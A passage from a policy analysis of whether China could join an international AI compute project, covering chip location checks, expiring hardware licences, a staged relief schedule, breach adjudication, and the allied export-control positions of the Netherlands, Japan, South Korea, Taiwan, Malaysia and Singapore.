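A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem more distant, but could not make a distant chip answer sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

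The chip signs its answer with a secret key to prove its identity. Someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key and put it in another device near the server, to make the chip appear to be in the right place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them instead of by a key. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of the chips in small tests, but it is only a proof of concept.

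Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already estimates location in this way. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool so they could prove to BIS which chips they had and where. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world total by the count Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress that week about how the company's chips had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

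The announcement leaves gaps. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Rotterdam from Shanghai but perhaps not Hong Kong from Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. The Russian article *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in early November the tool did not send locations to Nvidia automatically. The tool therefore helps honest customers prove where their chips are, but a dishonest customer might switch it off.

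The mandatory checks in the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed by late November, would go further. The chip industry's association called them "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

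CSET recommends combining remote checks with a few physical inspections. Even together, these would show only where a chip was, so an H200 in a declared data centre in Shanghai would pass every check while training a forbidden model.

#### Expiring licences and remote disabling

A chip could instead need a fresh digital licence every few weeks. Ansari describes one proposal in which a chip whose licence has run out falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. China's 800,000 chips would then do the work of 8,000. China could block a remote command to disable the chips by disconnecting them from the internet, but their licences would still run out.

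In the most detailed design Ansari reviews, each chip contains thousands of small circuits, each of which checks the licence and can shut down an essential part of the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits instead of one, but would have physical access to all of them.

Nobody has built a working prototype of a hardware lock strong enough to resist a government. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for chips with the locks to become widespread. A joint project could order these chips for its own use as soon as they were ready, but it could not add the locks to H200s that China already had. Simpler locks in the chips' built-in software might come sooner but would be easier to remove.

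Beijing would probably object to any of these methods, since it already suspected that Americans could shut down Nvidia's chips remotely. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia said in December 2025 that its tracking software had no kill switch. An expiring licence would give Washington the power that worries Beijing. The project could require several governments to agree before a licence lapsed, but the lock would be useless against China if China's agreement were necessary.

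American politicians are also divided. The CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, and its paper *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that Foster plans to propose a separate law in early 2027 requiring chips to have a valid licence to run. Some supporters of built-in security would still not rely on it in China. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing more exports in return for such security features, but not to China, which might get around them.

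### A staged schedule

The project could grant the most reversible relief first and wait for evidence before going further. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Step | What China receives | Evidence that opens the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First six months | Remote use of 2,000 chips outside China | The jobs match the records, and China declares its large data centres |
| 2. Next 12 months | Remote use of 20,000 chips | Inspectors count the chips at the declared sites and make surprise visits without finding a breach |
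| 3. Next two years | 10,000 B200s a month in declared data centres in China, up to 100,000 | Location checks and inspections account for every chip |
| 4. Afterwards | More chips, but only with expiring licences | Specialists from several members have tried and failed to break the lock |

The project could begin the first three steps without new chip designs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, concludes that governments could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware but would need major investment to verify others. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that governments could introduce within about a year. Finding undeclared data centres is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about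 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. China could hide 800,000 chips by spreading them over more than 80 sites.

With the limit in step 3, China could keep at most 100,000 B200s after a breach, however long it waited before defecting. These chips have the processing performance of about 227,000 H200s, much less than the 800,000 in the earlier example. Once China reached the limit, it could get a newer chip only by returning an old one.

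The schedule excludes chipmaking tools and secret training methods because they couldn't be taken back, however well China had behaved before receiving them. This would disappoint Beijing, which has asked for help with chip production. High-bandwidth memory might be a compromise. China would keep any memory it had received, but it couldn't use that memory to make more chips, as it could with chipmaking tools, and suppliers could stop further shipments.

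#### Who declares a breach

A chip might be missing because the state stole it or because someone mistyped an entry in a register. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if inspectors readily accept malfunction as an excuse, a side that cheats will use it to explain every anomaly. But if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The two sides should therefore agree on a series of increasingly thorough checks that ends by classifying the anomaly as either a technical error or a deliberate breach.

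In this example, the inspectors or any two members could report a suspected breach. Shipments would stop the same day, and the data centre's operator would suspend any disputed job. China would have 15 days to explain, and the inspectors could demand records, then a site visit, then access to the chips. The inspectors would publish a finding within 30 days. If they found a deliberate breach, or China refused them access, relief would end unless two-thirds of the votes, excluding China's, supported continuing it.

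The inspectors' finding matters because a reversed vote favours the largest member. Under Forethought's proposed shares, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to block any two-thirds majority. If no finding were required, it would need only an accusation from one other member before it could end the relief by voting against its continuation.

### If Washington withdraws first

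China has good reason to worry that the United States would withdraw relief even if China complied. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. It also restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier rules, as Epoch AI recounts.

The schedule makes this problem worse because the relief that Washington can most easily withdraw after a Chinese breach is also the easiest to withdraw without one. A treaty would make withdrawal more embarrassing but would not prevent it. The project could instead hold China's payments in a neutral bank and refund the unused part if China lost access without a finding against it. If China paid $400 million for its share of a data centre with a five-year life and lost access after two years, it would get back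 $240 million. The refund would not make up for the three years of computer use that Chinese researchers had expected.

Beijing's stronger protection is its control of rare earths, the metals in the powerful magnets used in cars, missiles and factory machinery. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined more than 90 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made more than 90 percent of the strongest permanent magnets. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets. The following month, Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it had run short of them. A chip cut-off would usually take longer to hurt China, because its developers could keep using the chips they already had.

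This leverage might deter Washington from breaking the agreement, but it could also deter Washington from punishing a real breach by China. Governments that depended on Chinese magnets would be tempted to accept a weak excuse for a missing shipment of chips. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare earth miner, in July 2025 to reduce this dependence, but the company does not expect to open its large new magnet factory until 2028.

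The agreement could put rare earths on the same schedule. China might grant longer export licences at each step, and could suspend them if Washington withdrew relief without a finding of defection. American companies would keep the magnets they had already received, just as China would keep its chips. If the companies had six months' supply in storage, they could stay open while the inspectors investigated. But Beijing might take a sudden increase in orders as a sign that Washington was preparing to leave.

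## What Chinese membership would do to allied controls

Washington could stop American shipments if China broke its commitments, but it needs allied governments to help keep China short of advanced chips. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, and TSMC makes its processor in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines from the Dutch company ASML, which gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes the equipment that coats the wafers with light-sensitive material, and SK Hynix of South Korea makes much of the chip's memory. If China joined a joint project, all of these countries' governments would have to decide whether to keep refusing sales to a partner.

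### What each government controls, and at what cost

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. It restricted the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines later. ASML has needed a Dutch licence for the better DUV models since September 2023 and for two older ones since September 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes an extension to some measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament that these rules treat all countries alike, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not a ban. His government could therefore approve more sales to China without changing any rule.

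ASML earned about €10.8 billion from China in 2025, or 33 percent of its €32.7 billion revenue, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects China's share of machine sales to be around 20 percent in 2026. But ASML also earns money from servicing machines it has already sold. Dassen has warned that a complete ban on servicing in China could cost 14 to 15 percent of revenue, which would have been nearly €5 billion in 2025.

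Washington secures Dutch cooperation partly by letting the Netherlands decide export applications itself if it adopts a matching rule. US rules normally don't cover a foreign machine bound for China if American parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. For certain lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, BIS reduced that share to zero, so a single American part brings the machine under US rules. BIS exempts the machine if the exporting country has its own controls on it. After the Dutch extended their rules in 2024, ASML said it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for the two older models, as Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* recounts.

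BIS did the same in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools. It exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and other countries with their own controls, but not exports from South Korea or Taiwan.

Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Hamamoto (2026), a Japanese compliance consultant, says Japan has tightened the rules three times since, most recently in February 2026. The rules don't name China either, but exporters can use general licences for sales to trusted countries and not for sales to China, as the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune explained when the first rules came out. China accounted for 42 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales in its 2024 financial year, and the company expected that share to be about 35 percent the next year, according to TrendForce. Chinese toolmakers are also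 taking business from Japanese, European and American ones.

Beijing can put pressure on Japan too. Since September, Chinese customs has required importers of a Japanese chipmaking chemical to leave deposits of up to 99.2 percent, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). China says the deposits are a response to unfairly low prices, so they aren't evidence that Beijing is punishing Japan for its tool controls, but they do give Japanese officials a reason to be careful.

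South Korea is exposed to American export controls through its companies' memory chip factories in China, which need American tools. Samsung's are in Xi'an, and SK Hynix's are in Wuxi and Dalian. BIS gave both companies standing permission to import the tools, withdrew it at the end of 2025, and then approved only a year's supply for 2026. The South Korean government therefore has a strong reason not to annoy the United States before the next approval. Since December 2024, the foreign direct product rule has also covered Korean high-bandwidth memory. Reuters had reported earlier that year that about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory came from China.

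Germany matters mainly because Zeiss sells optics to ASML. Goods generally move between EU countries without an export licence, as the law firm Kneppelhout notes, so the Dutch licence requirement for the finished machine keeps German mirrors out of China. Germany added some chipmaking equipment to its own control list in 2024. Its wider commercial interests in China, especially in cars, give it a reason to avoid a dispute over machines that another country exports.

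Taiwan put Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. China accounted for 11 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and North America for 70 percent. TSMC also can't make advanced chips without American tools, and Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, so Taiwan is less able than the Netherlands to refuse an American request.

### Why Wassenaar is not the main instrument

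These rules would be hard to coordinate through the obvious forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The members include Russia but not Taiwan, and all of them must consent to any change in the lists. The lists also describe goods rather than buyers, and each country decides its own licences, so Wassenaar can't impose a common policy of refusing China.

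Wassenaar has still had some effect. Shilov, in *ASML's China Export Sanctions Came Too Late, Contends Dutch Politician*, attributes the Dutch restrictions on extreme ultraviolet machines to it. No equivalent rule covered the better deep ultraviolet machines, and SMIC used them to make an advanced phone chip for Huawei. In a 2023 letter to the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government promised to propose international controls on such equipment but to act nationally in the meantime. The international regimes can still agree on less contentious goods. According to Baker McKenzie, Japan added several items to its export controls in February 2026 to carry out such agreements.

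A joint project couldn't easily use Wassenaar to approve an exception for China, since Russia could demand something in return. It also wouldn't need to, because its members could issue licences themselves as long as Washington, The Hague, Tokyo and the others agreed on what to allow.

### What happened when CoCom made an exception for China

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The committee was not based on a treaty, and its members had to agree unanimously.

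During the Korean War, CoCom's members adopted stricter export limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and it argued that China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union anyway. Most of the other members soon followed, but the United States kept its own embargo until 1971.

In 1985 CoCom's members agreed to ease its rules for China. For 27 categories of goods, they could approve many exports themselves instead of submitting each application to the whole committee. Western governments saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and applications for China had been slowing the committee's work. The controls on the Soviet Union stayed in force.

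After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Washington got CoCom to halt further easing. A US law passed early the next year required the president to seek a suspension. But CoCom left the 1985 rules in place, and China kept the equipment it had bought. As the Cold War ended, CoCom shortened its lists of controlled goods, which helped China too. Its members dissolved it in 1994.

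The 1985 exception lasted because the members had chosen it together and all their exporters could use it. Britain's 1957 decision shows what an ally may do when a restriction reduces its trade and appears to achieve little. After the 1989 massacre, the allies agreed only to stop relaxing controls further. A joint project that promised to restore earlier restrictions after a Chinese breach would be promising more than CoCom managed.

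The comparison is limited because China bought from CoCom's members but never had a vote in the committee. China also wasn't the main target of the controls in 1985, so an exception for it left their purpose intact. It is the main target of today's chip controls, so a large exception would remove much of their purpose.

### If a narrow exception holds

Suppose the project gives its Chinese members remote use of 20,000 chips in the Netherlands, under a US licence. Every government still denies China advanced chipmaking tools, and the US still limits the chips China can import.

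The Korean factories in China offer some evidence that this can work. From October 2022, BIS let Samsung and SK Hynix bring in tools that it would have refused to Chinese competitors, and the Netherlands and Japan still introduced their own controls in 2023. However, the factories belong to companies from an allied country, which makes the exception easier to defend than one for Chinese companies.

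The exception would be more likely to last if the same countries that bore the cost of the controls also benefited from relaxing them. That depends on what China receives:

| What China gets through the project | Firms that would probably sell more | Firms that would still forgo sales in China |
|---|---|---|
| A seat and votes | None directly | Chip, memory and tool makers |
| Remote use of chips abroad | Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers | Toolmakers, and Nvidia for its newest chips |
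| AI chips in China | Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers | Toolmakers |
| Chipmaking tools in China | ASML, Tokyo Electron, American toolmakers | Few, but TSMC and Samsung would face stronger Chinese rivals |

In July 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, welcomed the news that Nvidia could sell the H20 in China again, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. ASML benefits less directly. It can sell more machines in Taiwan if TSMC needs them to fill Nvidia's orders, but it still has to turn away buyers in China.

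Remote access therefore seems the safest exception for the alliance. It sends no American goods to Chinese companies, so Dutch and Japanese competitors could not complain that they have to withhold their goods while American companies sell theirs, and everyone can see where the chips are. The founders would also need to agree in writing on the exception, including a limit on the number of chips, before China joined. Under Forethought's choice of founders, the governments whose licences matter most would take part in that decision, except for Taiwan's.

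### If allies ask why they should forgo sales

The exception could instead persuade other governments that the controls no longer serve a common purpose. The best evidence for this is the Dutch reaction to American sales of AI chips to China. In November 2026, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the United States seemed to have a double standard because it wanted new restrictions from its allies while sending China very advanced AI chips, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). "That doesn't add up," he said, as translated in Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

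He was arguing against the MATCH Act, a pending US bill on chipmaking tools. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, including a presumption that they would refuse sales to China. If they didn't, the US would impose restrictions on their companies. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* collects these remarks from Western news agencies. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but the Dutch government makes the same objection to foreign laws in its own answers to parliament.

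These officials don't reject the controls. Sjoerdsma told Bloomberg in June that he wanted to keep sensitive technology from places where it could harm Dutch security, but that this "must happen on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. He had an obvious reason to bring up the H200, since he was trying to stop a bill that would hurt ASML. The complaint shows how a European minister would argue if China joined a joint project, but not that Sjoerdsma would relax Dutch licensing.

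The American reversals cannot explain all of the discontent. In September 2024, ten months before Washington promised licences for the H20, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the national security case for the restrictions was "getting harder and harder" to make, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*.

There is little evidence from outside the Netherlands. Chatham House argues that US policy changes, including on the H200, have made planning harder for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, but it quotes no official from any of them. Japan has tightened its rules twice since July 2025. This is only weak evidence against erosion, because Japan had announced one change before the H20 reversal and made the other to carry out international agreements.

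Any weakening of the controls would be hard to see at first. A government could start by approving more applications to service old machines, or by accepting a Chinese buyer's word about what a new one was for. Leniency on servicing would probably matter most. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their equipment.

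Companies could also argue that refusing sales only helps Chinese competitors. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October 2026 that losing access to the company's tools would give China "a lot more motivation" to make its own. But he added that China still had a very long way to go, so he doesn't think the controls will create a serious rival soon.

If allied controls eroded, Washington could withdraw the exemptions that let allies decide their own export licence applications, and the controls might then survive without allied consent. But it would be awkward to force the Netherlands to refuse chipmaking machines to China while giving Chinese companies computing power at a Dutch site. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, has said that "all European Union instruments remain available" if the MATCH Act passes, and a joint project would need European governments to pay for it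 and host its computers.

### If China helps enforce a rule against outsiders

A larger change would be to stop aiming the controls at China. Under Belfield's agreement or MIRI's halt, suppliers would sell chips only to countries that followed certain safety rules. If China joined on those terms, it would have to hold its own exporters to the same restriction.

This would fit Dutch and Japanese law fairly well, since neither country's rules name China. Members would find it harder to agree on what they could sell to each other. If membership opened the market for chipmaking tools, ASML and Tokyo Electron would gain customers, but Taiwan and South Korea would be helping equip their competitors. Members could avoid this by keeping separate limits on tools, as MIRI proposes, but China would then be enforcing a system that still denied it the tools, which are what it most wants.

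China would also have to block sales that its companies wanted to make. It would lose few sales by doing so now, because Huawei can't make enough AI chips for the Chinese market. A promise made now would therefore be little evidence of what China would do in five years if Huawei had chips to spare and a customer in Russia or Pakistan wanted them.

China's record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, gives some reason for doubt. Since China joined in 2004, its companies have built four more reactors in Pakistan, although the group's rules forbid such sales to countries that don't accept international safeguards at all their nuclear sites. Beijing claimed that an older agreement covered the reactors. Other members objected but couldn't stop the sales. But China did accept the group's rules for most of its nuclear trade, which it might not have done outside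 the group.

Beijing dislikes being a target of American "long-arm jurisdiction," but that wouldn't necessarily stop it from applying similar controls to others. In October 2025 it announced rules that claimed authority over some foreign products containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, and suspended them the next month as part of the trade truce. It is much less certain that Beijing would use such controls against developing countries, whose interests it claims to represent.

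For the rule to work, members would need to keep a common register of chips, agree on how to decide who could buy them, and punish any member whose exporters cheated. No government is known to be preparing any of this with China, so this outcome has the least evidence for it.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Some countries outside the project already have reason to feel badly treated. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company without the right American connections needs a US licence to import even one advanced AI chip, while Chinese companies can together use up to 757 H200s in a Dutch data centre without a licence. If the project then obtained a licence for its Chinese members to use 20,000 H200s, they would get more computing power than many Malaysian companies could, even though Chinese smugglers had caused the restrictions on Malaysia.

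BIS could answer that it restricts Malaysia and Singapore because chips sent there may end up in China. Chatham House mentions allegations that both countries have served as grey markets. The project wouldn't remove this risk. Chinese companies have applied for 3.4 million American chips, and remote use of 20,000 would meet less than 1 percent of that demand, so smugglers would still have many customers.

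Malaysia and Singapore have been helping Washington control chip exports. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring 30 days' notice before anyone exported or transshipped American AI chips, and Singapore had already charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Both governments could become less diligent if China gained access to the chips by joining a project that hadn't invited them. Neither has said how it would react, so this is a guess based on their interests.

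Malaysia could also buy chips from Huawei. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement almost immediately. If China helped enforce a common rule, Malaysia could lose access to both Huawei and Nvidia. The fairest solution would be to let Malaysia and Singapore qualify for membership on the same terms as China. The project would also benefit from including Malaysia, which packages and tests about 13 percent of the world's chips.

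### Taiwan

Taiwan, whose factories matter most, would be the hardest participant to include alongside China. Beijing regards it as a Chinese province and opposes its membership of organisations made up of states. Under Forethought's proposal, Taiwan would not be a founder, so it might have to apply after China had joined.

China and Taiwan have joined the same international bodies before. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002, weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory". It also belongs to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, as "Chinese Taipei". But both bodies deal with trade, and neither gives its members a share in technology that could decide a war between them.

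If Taiwan joined the project before China, it could be treated as it was in the Asian Development Bank. Taiwan was a founding member of the bank in 1966. When China joined in 1986, the bank changed Taiwan's name to "Taipei, China" without its consent, and Taiwan boycotted the next two annual meetings. Taiwan kept its membership and its vote, which is more than it would have at the start of Forethought's project.

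Taiwan could follow the project's export rules without joining, as it already does with Wassenaar's lists. That would be tolerable if the project gave China only limited remote access. It would be much less tolerable if the members jointly decided who could buy advanced chips, because Beijing, but not Taipei, would then have a say over Taiwan's most important export. A chip register would raise a similar problem because it would have to start at TSMC's factories, and Taiwan would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. Inspectors from Japan or the Netherlands might be acceptable to both sides.

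TSMC could also join without its government. Forethought would admit companies worth more than $1 trillion, including TSMC, but would give them no votes. The project would then have a direct agreement with the company that made its chips. But Taiwan's government would still control TSMC's exports from the island and could refuse a licence if it thought the project was strengthening China in a way that harmed Taiwan.
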